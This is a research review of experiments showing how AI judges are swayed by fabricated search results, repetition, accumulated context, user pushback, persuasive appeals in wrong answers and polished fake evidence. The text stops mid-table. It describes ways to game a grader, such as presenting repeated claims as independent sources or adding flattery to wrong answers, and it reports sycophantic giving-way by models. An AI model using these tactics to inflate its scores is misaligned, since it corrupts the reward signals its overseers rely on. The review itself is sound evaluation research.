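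A judge that can search the web doesn't choose how many pages it reads or who wrote them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of fabricated pages affects a model's verdict. Their 540 claims are all about things that do not exist, such as a seventh member of a real pop group, and range from highly plausible to impossible.

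The researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B ten search results at a time and varied how many were fabricated articles supporting the claim. The rest were real pages on related topics that did not mention the claim's invented subject. Model agents instructed to promote the claim wrote the fabricated articles, so ten of them provided no more independent evidence than one.

Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims without any search results. With one fabricated article among the ten results, it accepted 88.1%, and with five or more it accepted at least 98.0%. Acceptance should not have risen with the number of fabricated articles, but it generally did, and the first article accounted for most of the increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted most claims after a single report. Removing duplicates would do little to protect such a judge, because a single source is enough for it to accept most claims.

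Nothing in the search results contradicted the fabricated articles. A real search might return a page listing all the members of the pop group, which would give the model a reason to doubt the articles. The findings also come from one small model.

Yu and colleagues describe a case in which a stronger model, GPT-5.5, ran agents in a simulated network where they could write articles and find one another's work. One agent had to decide whether Xiaomi had released the Smart Band Rowan, a wristband that does not exist. Its first search returned one fabricated article and two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. The agent said it was uncertain because the other pages did not confirm the release and it lacked independent evidence.

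In the next round, the agent's search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the original fabricator and two by agents that had since accepted the claim. The agent now accepted it too and published its own article. It had applied the right standard to a single article, but not when other authors repeated the story. But this is one case, and a message the agent received from a neighbour that accepted the claim may have influenced it as much as the articles did.

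### Stronger models and time to reason

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old, and most answered with little or no reasoning. Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models. They gave four models a series of puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports about an unknown fact. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which reports shared a source, and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. The models estimated the probability of the fact, and the researchers compared these estimates with the exact probability.

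Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the agreeing reports almost exactly right. When three reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, both models gave them a weight of 1.70. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight at every level of dependence, and treated three exact copies as worth 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave them too little weight, and moved less than a third as far from the starting probability as the evidence justified.

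The strongest models can therefore work out how much a copy should count when they have the necessary facts. However, Opus and Sol could reason before answering, though at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna could not, so the difference in results may be due to reasoning rather than model strength. The prompts also disclosed how the reports depended on one another, so no model had to notice that two texts came from the same source. A judge reading web pages or a long conversation has to notice this for itself, and GPT-5.5 apparently failed to do so.

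*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the models it covers are somewhat sensitive to dependence between messages. But it also finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that the message came from that source. The developer of a dishonest system could exploit this by having the system present its repetitions of a claim as confirmations from separate sources.

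Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning or free-form answers could have produced different results. In the news experiment, Metales and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to the least reasoning its settings allowed. Telling a model to disregard repetition, or fine-tuning it to do so, also changes the results, so the raw effects describe a judge without these safeguards. None of the experiments here gave the strongest current models ordinary text containing copies that weren't labeled as copies, along with enough time to reason about it.

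None of these experiments tests a model on scoring another model's answer, which is the most common task of an LLM judge. A developer could test whether repetition sways a judge in this task by writing two versions of each wrong answer, one that states a false claim once and one that states it four times in different words. The first version would need harmless filler to make it as long as the second, because judges favour longer answers. If the judge scored the repetitive version higher for accuracy, a model trained on those scores could learn to repeat its false claims.

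## Do a model's views shift as material accumulates in its context?

As a judge works through a long queue in one session, its context fills with other claims, documents it has consulted and its own earlier verdicts. Any of these could affect its next verdict, even if no claim appears twice.

### Learning from examples

If a prompt contains ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then an eleventh with no label, a language model will usually supply the right label. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples change the model's answer without changing its weights. A judge's past verdicts also consist of claims followed by labels, so they may act as examples even if nobody meant them to.

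To test whether examples can override what a model learned in training, researchers swap the labels, so that good reviews are labeled "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could follow the swapped labels after 16 examples of each. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that swapped labels changed the models' predictions, but the usual meanings kept some influence even when examples filled the whole context. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone also worked poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, while fine-tuning did much better. An AI judge with a run of wrong verdicts in its context is in a similar position, so its mistakes may influence later verdicts without fully overriding what it learned in training.

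*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) found that performance on ordinary tasks was still rising after 2,000 examples. Performance also depended strongly on whether examples with the same label were grouped together, as they would be if a judge saw a long run of bad outputs. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that accuracy rose at first as examples were added, then fell below its level with no examples, and that the length of the prompt was enough to cause the fall.

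In a long session, the accumulated examples could therefore shift a judge's criterion, or the length could lower its discrimination. Large numbers of examples can also weaken the safeguards a model acquired in training.

### Examples as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an influential account of how language models learn from examples in their context. In their account, a model trained on many kinds of document infers what a set of examples has in common and continues in the same way. Each example is therefore evidence about how to answer.

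In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, each independent source multiplied the odds of a claim by three. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each example adds a fixed amount to the log odds. In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for this with the formula

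log[p / (1 − p)] = b + γN^(1−α)

Here p is the probability that the model answers as the examples do, and N is the number of examples. The starting log odds, b, are negative if the model would not normally answer that way. The parameter γ is the strength of the evidence, and α (between 0 and 1) sets how quickly further examples lose value. The table shows the result for the made-up values b = −3, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5.

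| Examples | Probability of answering as they do |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 27% |
| 32 | 46% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 128 | 93% |

Doubling the number of examples raises the probability that the model follows them only slightly at first, then much more, until the probability approaches its ceiling. The probability passes 50% at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 36 examples here.

Bigelow and colleagues measured this curve in Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples. Its answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. On five sets of yes-or-no questions, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 on average with measurements not used to fit it. The researchers found a similar curve when the examples taught the model to label financial news with swapped sentiment words.

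If a judge's own verdicts act as examples, its answers could change shortly after a check early in the session finds nothing wrong. The direction would depend on the verdicts. A judge that has correctly rejected 90 of its last 100 claims has mostly rejections in its context, so a queue full of falsehoods could make it stricter. A judge that has accepted many of the false claims could become more lenient.

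### How well the account fits

A good fit does not prove that models reason in a Bayesian way, because other formulas fit about as well. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a related formula and compared it with three others on small models they had trained on artificial data. A simple S-shaped formula had the lowest error when they fitted each formula to a whole curve. The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of each curve from its first 5%, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the next best.

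Coin flips allow a stricter test because the correct estimate can be calculated exactly. If a model starts with no view about a coin and sees h heads in n flips, its estimate of the chance of heads should be (1 + h) / (2 + n). After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 74.5%. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models 100 flips one at a time and tracked their predictions. The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

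In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models 100 flips of a coin that favoured heads for the first 50 and tails for the last 50. The models' estimates followed the recent flips more closely than Bayes' rule would if it weighted every flip equally. A formula that gradually discounts older flips fitted the estimates better. An AI judge with the same tendency would be influenced most by its latest cases.

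Gupta and colleagues also compared examples with instructions. In models without instruction training, a sentence stating the coin's bias had little effect on predictions, but three example flips improved them markedly. The sentence had somewhat more effect on instruction-trained models, the kind developers use as judges. Even so, a context full of lenient verdicts may weaken the effect of a rubric that tells a judge to be strict.

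Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the view that models learn from their context by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect future evidence to move its estimate in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted the estimate to account for that expectation. In three experiments, they found that models violated this requirement.

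Models may both infer structure from their context and copy recent patterns. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words that followed the connections of two hidden networks, a grid and a ring. If the model only copied recent word pairs, its internal activity should have blended the two networks, but it represented them separately, and altering that activity changed its predictions. Other results pointed to copying, so the researchers concluded that the model did both. It is therefore safer to use the formula to describe how influence grows than to explain why it grows.

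Conversation can also distort how a model uses evidence. Samanta and colleagues revealed a patient's symptoms to each model in stages, either as plain facts with neutral acknowledgements or in a conversation with a simulated patient who described them accurately. Five of the seven models assigned a lower probability to the correct level of urgency in the conversation, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

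### Ten rounds of argument and 80,000 words of reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used arguments and books, which are more like the material a judge reads than coin flips and word networks are. They asked models a set of questions, gave them a long task, and asked the same questions again with everything from the task still in context.

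For two of the tasks, debate and persuasion, the researchers chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions on which a pair of models from different families disagreed. One safety question asked for a guide to thanking public officials with gifts under a fictional future law. One model would write the guide and the other would refuse. In the debate task, each model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the persuasion task, only one model tried to persuade the other, using an assigned technique such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy.

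The other two tasks involved no attempt to persuade. In the reading task, a model summarised up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. In the research task, it searched the web for material on the same works and wrote a report. The questions asked before and after the tasks came from political surveys and covered 51 topics, such as gun control and single-use plastics.

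Geng and colleagues measured both the models' stated beliefs and their behaviour. For stated belief, each model chose between a statement supporting a position and one opposing it. For behaviour, it was given a task in which its choice of action or software tool implied a position. For example, a model might choose a statement supporting veganism, or book a vegan restaurant. A second model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position each action reflected.

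The table shows the percentage of positions that changed. The first figure in each cell is for stated belief and the second for behaviour. The persuasion figures are for the technique of presenting facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
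| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

Argument changed more stated positions than reading did in every model tested with both. GPT-5 reversed more than half of its positions after debate, but the researchers had picked cases on which capable models disagreed, so many of its original answers may have been close calls.

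A changed answer is also not always an error, because these were moral, safety and political questions, and a good argument about a dilemma may justify a different answer. The shifts would still be a problem for a company that uses the model as a judge, because two copies with different material in their contexts could give different verdicts on the same output.

Stated belief and behaviour did not always change together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions after debate but 40.0% of its actions. When researchers varied the length of persuasion for GPT-5 and Claude, most of the change in stated belief came in the early rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing up to the tenth round. A developer who monitors an agent only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss changes in its behaviour.

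More reading did not always produce a larger shift. Geng and colleagues compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Longer passages from the conservative works generally changed more answers. With the progressive works, changes usually came early or not at all. The models mostly leaned progressive at the start, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

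Some of the changes after reading may have had nothing to do with the text. Conservative reading moved Claude Sonnet 4's stated answers 4.5 percentage points towards the conservative side, and progressive reading moved them 4.5 points the other way. But the table shows that 18.4% of its answers changed, so nearly two in five of the changes must have gone against the text. Models often answer a borderline question differently on a second attempt, and the main results include no comparison with models that answered twice without reading anything in between. The net shifts are a better guide to the influence of reading. Claude's net shift was about a quarter of its 18.4%, while DeepSeek V3.1's was 11.5 points after conservative reading, close to its 12.2% in the table.

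The researchers also tested which sentences mattered by hiding those most closely related to each question, for ten of the survey topics. With 200 sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after conservative reading, the same as with the full text. Geng and colleagues conclude that a work's overall framing has more influence than its specific arguments. However, they chose which sentences to hide by how similar their meaning was to the question, so they may have missed arguments that bear on it less directly.

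### Text that never states the claim

If framing matters more than content, a model might accept a false claim more readily after reading about another subject. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with nine false claims about wind energy, such as "Wind turbines do not work in the winter", and nine related true ones. Five open-weight models had to accept or reject each claim, either on its own or after a passage of 150 to 200 words about an everyday activity. None of the passages stated the claim or gave facts about wind turbines.

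The researchers wrote eight passages for each pair of claims and showed the same passages before the true claim and the false one. They also varied the question format and the order of the two answers. The table shows the average probability each model gave to accepting a claim.

| Model and claims | No passage | After a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, false claims | 17.4% | 25.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B, false claims | 13.6% | 36.4% |
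| Qwen3-32B, false claims | 8.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, false claims | 11.9% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, false claims | 17.3% | 33.3% |
| All five, false claims | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| All five, true claims | 88.6% | 88.8% |

One short passage doubled the models' average acceptance of false claims and left their acceptance of true ones almost unchanged. Acceptance of false claims rose in all five models. Averaged across models, it rose for each of the nine false claims, by about 4 to 27 percentage points.

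This differs from general leniency, which would also have raised acceptance of the true claims. Acceptance of those claims had less room to rise, but that does not seem to be the whole explanation. If the passages had shifted the true claims as far as the false ones in standard deviations, acceptance of true claims would have reached about 96%. When average probabilities are treated as acceptance rates, the models became both worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.8) and more willing to accept claims overall (c fell from −0.06 to −0.32).

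At least one of the passages was related to its claim by analogy, though. One of the false claims is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes needs changing every 500 hours. A passage for that claim does not mention turbines, but it describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of lubricating fluid, and a model could apply that pattern to turbines. The researchers compared the passages with no passage at all, not with a neutral text chosen to avoid such parallels, so the experiment does not show that any unrelated text would have the same effect. The risk for a judge may come from applying the pattern of one case to another.

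Zheng and colleagues found something similar when models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of packaging and customer service were irrelevant to the right answer, but praise of a wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17.1. Mentioning the product mattered far more than whether the review was positive or negative. Similarly, repetition can raise people's ratings of something regardless of their initial opinion of it.

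Passages also influenced stronger models, though the researchers tested these models on a different task. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7 chose between cautious and less cautious options in everyday work. One cautious option, for example, was to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets before using it on all eighty. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the less cautious option about half the time with no passage, and 0.5% of the time after reading about failures in other organisations.

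These questions had no correct answer, and some extra caution after a report of failures may be sensible. The three models also answered without reasoning first, though reasoning may not reduce the shift. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering the same kind of question, reports of success moved its choices by 55 percentage points, compared with 31 without reasoning.

Each test used a single passage, so the results show how easily nearby text can influence a verdict, but not whether the influence builds up over a long session. A second passage might strengthen the effect of the first, cancel it or make no difference.

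### What outlasts the session

A judge that starts the next case in a fresh context can't be influenced by what it read in the last one. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a fresh context within a single case too. One session would gather the relevant facts and their sources, and a new one would decide from those alone. They have not tested this, and they point out that the first session could leave out or distort facts that the second one needs.

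Saved memory could undo the benefit of starting a new session. Geng and colleagues cite it as one reason context now accumulates without the user noticing, but they measured the shifts immediately after each task and did not test how long the shifts last. Whether saved memory has this effect may depend on what the system saves. A list of verdicts could serve as examples in the next session, while a note that a source is reliable could affect every later claim from that source. To test this, researchers could let a model read a long text and save its usual notes, then repeat the questions in a new session that contains only the notes.

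Fine-tuning has more lasting effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared false information in a prompt with false information in training data. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible news events to obvious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. For prompting, they wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the most effective one. For fine-tuning, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

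The prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the false facts in practical work. For instance, a model that had taken in the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F might write that temperature into the software for an oven. The two kinds of model differed when the researchers challenged them. The researchers told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false facts. The fine-tuned models mostly kept all but the most obviously false ones, and sometimes tried to convince Claude that it was wrong.

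What a model reads in its context may therefore have a shallower effect than what it learns in training. This suggests that checking a judgment again in the same session could correct some errors caused by the context, but would be less likely to correct errors in the weights. But the prompted models used the false facts until someone questioned them, so a judge that nobody challenges may keep relying on such facts.

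Slocum and colleagues implanted these facts deliberately, with tens of thousands of documents that all supported the same falsehood. Review work would not normally produce anything so one-sided. A judge would more likely pick up false beliefs because a company trained it on the previous judge's logs, including the false claims that judge approved. The experiment does not show how many such mistakes it would take to implant a belief. But fine-tuning worked best on plausible falsehoods, which are also the ones a judge is most likely to approve and pass on to its successor.

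## Do model judges give way to pushback, persuasive text and earlier scores?

An LLM judge can change its verdict even in a short session. A single objection, a fluent defence of a wrong answer, or a low score left in the prompt from an earlier round of review can be enough to reverse it, though none of these changes the quality of the answer under review.

### How models learn to agree

Most LLM judges are general-purpose assistants given a scoring prompt, so they keep the tendencies they acquired in training. One is sycophancy, which training on human approval can reward if raters prefer answers that match their own views.

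Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

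*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a narrower account than earlier work. Across three preference datasets, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that rewards favoured agreement with a mistaken user on only 30–40% of questions. A judge trained on such preferences would probably give way in some cases but not others.

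### The same argument in conversation and side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models accept an argument more readily when a user makes it in reply to them. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer, including reasoning, from another model. The original answer was right in roughly half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

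In the conversational version, the challenger's reasoning was presented as the user's next message. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt contained the question and both answers, and the model was asked to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

| Model | In conversation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
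| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often in conversation, although the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. The three Llama models had the largest differences, at 24 to 37 percentage points. The eighth model, GPT-4o mini, gave up correct answers less often in conversation.

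The challenger was right in about half of the cases, so giving way was sometimes correct. The next table therefore shows how often the eight models, on average, accepted right challenges and how often they accepted wrong ones. It also gives the discrimination (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from these averages, where a lower c means that the models gave way more readily. Both values are rough because the models differ so much.

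| How the model met the other answer | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| In conversation, full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| In conversation, half the reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| In conversation, formal, no reasoning | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| In conversation, casual assertion, no reasoning | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

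The form of the challenge affected how readily the models gave way much more than how well they told right challenges from wrong ones. The models dropped three quarters of their correct answers after a casual assertion of a rival answer, but only a sixth after a formal message containing the same rival answer. Neither message gave reasons. Tone may not fully explain the difference, because only the formal message asked the model to take its earlier analysis into account.

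The models did respond to the quality of arguments. In a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model scored the reasoning in the original answer and in the rebuttal. When the models gave way, the rebuttal scored slightly higher than the original answer on average, and when they held firm, the original scored higher.

### Challenging a verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) challenged judges after they had given a verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, chose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. The researchers then repeated the original prompt, neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, or argued for the answer it had rejected.

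Repeating the prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and neutral requests to reconsider changed none. Challenges reversed 49% of verdicts overall, and 74% when they claimed that experts disagreed. Testing these judges only by repeating the prompt would therefore miss how often they reverse their verdicts when challenged.

The reversals reduced the judges' agreement with people. Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs, and about two thirds of the original verdicts agreed with them. The judges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with people and 45% of those that agreed. Because most verdicts had originally agreed, 64% of the reversals moved away from the human preference.

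In a second experiment, the researchers chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but did not move towards the answers that the challenges favoured. The reported figures imply that the judges reversed about 18% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and 21% of those that it supported. They seem to have reacted more to being questioned than to the content of the challenge.

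That result is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which challenges that opposed the verdict reversed it 49% of the time. It is therefore unclear how often an ordinary objection would succeed. In both experiments, challenges reversed far more verdicts than neutral requests did, and claims about experts had the largest effect.

The judges' stated confidence was of little use for predicting which verdicts a challenge would reverse, because it was always between 70 and 100. Verdicts given at 95 may still be less likely to be reversed than those given at 75. Disagreement between the two judges was a better warning sign. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts where the judges had originally disagreed and 43% where they had agreed, although they had disagreed on only 17 pairs.

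A judge's explanation is also a poor guide to why it reached its verdict. After a reversal, the judge's new explanation usually had little in common with its first one. Kim and Khashabi saw the same in their conversation logs, where models seldom apologised but discarded or altered their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, attached accurate, swapped or meaningless labels to pairs of summaries and found that judges often rationalised in line with the labels. A reviewer who reads only the final explanation may therefore find a coherent case for a verdict that the judge reached for another reason.

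### Does repeating an objection help?

Repeating an objection adds no new evidence, so by Bayes' rule it should not change a judge's assessment. None of the experiments here directly tests whether it does, because whenever the researchers challenged a judge more than once, they changed the challenge.

Dutta and Moharir came closest. They put 59 verdicts through three challenges in a row:

| After the challenge based on | Verdicts that differed from the original |
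|---|---|
| Doubt | 10.2% |
| Expert disagreement | 39.0% |
| Evidence | 18.6% |

Of the 59 verdicts, 27 changed at least once, but many had returned to the original by the end, so the effect of pressure did not simply accumulate. Someone who could stop the conversation when the verdict suited them would succeed more often than the last row suggests.

These figures do not isolate the effect of repetition, because the kind of challenge changed each time. The ten-round persuasion experiment by Geng and colleagues, where most of the change in stated positions came early, has the same problem.

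Researchers could test whether repetition matters by making the same objection once to some verdicts and four times to others. For a third group, they would make the objection once and then send three neutral requests to reconsider, to separate the effect of repetition from that of a longer conversation. The answer matters most where an AI system can reply to its judge, because the system can object as many times as its developer allows.

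### Persuasion inside a wrong answer

Even if a company stops users from arguing with a judge, the answers the judge scores can still contain persuasive language. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such language to wrong solutions to problems from six maths benchmarks. They tried seven kinds of appeal, including flattery, pity and claims of expert approval. The mathematics stayed the same, so a fair judge would have given the same score or a lower one.

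All 14 judges gave higher scores in response to the appeals in at least some cases. Results for four of them on the six benchmarks provide 24 comparisons for each kind of appeal. References to the judge's own past assessments raised the average score in 22 of the 24, by 3.55% across those 22. Appeals to pity raised it in only seven. Larger models were not much less susceptible, and combining several appeals raised scores more.

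Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave wrong solutions an average of 3.48 out of 5 without persuasion, and the most effective appeal raised this to 3.59. The high starting score is the larger problem, though some of it may be fair credit for correct steps. Even a small increase can matter, because training can amplify it.

Hwang and colleagues used only wrong solutions in these tests, so we can't tell whether persuasion made the judges worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones or would have raised the scores of right solutions just as much.

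### Ordinary explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 multimodal judges, which can read images as well as text. Each judge received a medical image, chart or other picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers used 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and varied only the explanation that came with them.

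| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 76.7% | – |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 |

Plausible explanations made the judges accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The average change in d′, which measures how well the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because they also accepted more right answers. A company that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its judges were accepting about 13 more wrong answers in every hundred.

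Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain explanation. The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no relationship between how rhetorical an explanation was and how much it misled the judges. The main risk in ordinary use may therefore come from the honest-sounding explanations that a model writes for every answer, without any intent to manipulate.

The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text with no information about the question made the judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. With an explanation that matched the question, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10% when the added text was generic.

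Knowing the answer helped judges reject wrong answers, but persuasive explanations still led them to accept more. The researchers built a separate set of 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time. On these, the judges rejected 84% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 77% of those given with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but persuasive explanations lowered its rejection rate by about seven percentage points.

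Open-weight models were affected most, losing about 20 points on average in the main test. Two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. But Luna became easier to mislead on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so its resistance may not extend to other tasks.

### Evidence that other models have polished

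Unlike an explanation, which argues for an answer, fabricated evidence supplies false facts to support it. The experiments on search results showed that even one fabricated article can persuade a small model. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the quality of such evidence matters. The researchers created 4,800 false claims by distorting real news articles, then had language models write supporting evidence and revise it over several rounds to make it harder to refute.

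The models under test rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the averages for the subtlest claims:

| Model | Claim alone | First draft of evidence | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
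| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

First drafts hardly changed the ratings, and in some models they lowered them slightly. Most of the increase came from a single round of revision. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0% across the models, from scores that started near the bottom of the scale. Qwen2.5-32B's rating nearly doubled, from 1.90 to 3.69, a rise of 45% of the scale's range.

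Improving the evidence affected ratings more than adding to it. One polished item raised GPT-5's ratings by up to 85.4%, and each further item added less than the one before. The ratings also affected the models' recommendations. In a test of 800 requests for advice, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims was 23.1% higher with reasoning than without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is coherent and too little to whether it is true. This comparison used only one model, so the result may not hold for others.

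Believing the evidence was sometimes reasonable, because the claims concerned news events that a model might know nothing about, and human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence to be credible. The results show that a judge cannot rely on how credible a document looks, but they do not show whether the models had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, because the researchers did not test true claims with genuine evidence.

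### Advocates in legal cases

In the experiments so far, judges heard from only one side or answered questions that had a right answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both parties. Models in 20 configurations then read the facts and one argument for each side, and decided who should win.

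The four advocates argued randomly assigned sides of the cases, so each should have won half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58–70% of cases on average, and 63–91% in the most unequal pairing. Some of this advantage is desirable, because a judge should respond to better arguments. Giving advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case helped them slightly, which suggests that legal content had some influence on the outcomes.

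It is less clear that the judges were rewarding the quality of the arguments. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their judgments are not a reliable standard either.

Swapping the order of the parties also reversed between 11% and 58% of decisions, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, was the most affected. It had also seemed the hardest to persuade, because the stronger advocate won only 58–59% of its cases on average, the lowest share for any judge. That was probably because it couldn't tell the arguments apart. When it was shown only one side's arguments, it changed 82% of its decisions.

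That last figure comes from a further test, in which each judge first decided a case without seeing any arguments. The researchers then gave it an argument for the party it had ruled against, in a fresh prompt in one version and as a reply to its first decision in the other. The table shows how often some of the judges switched sides.

| Judge | Fresh prompt | Reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|
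| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 11% | 55% |
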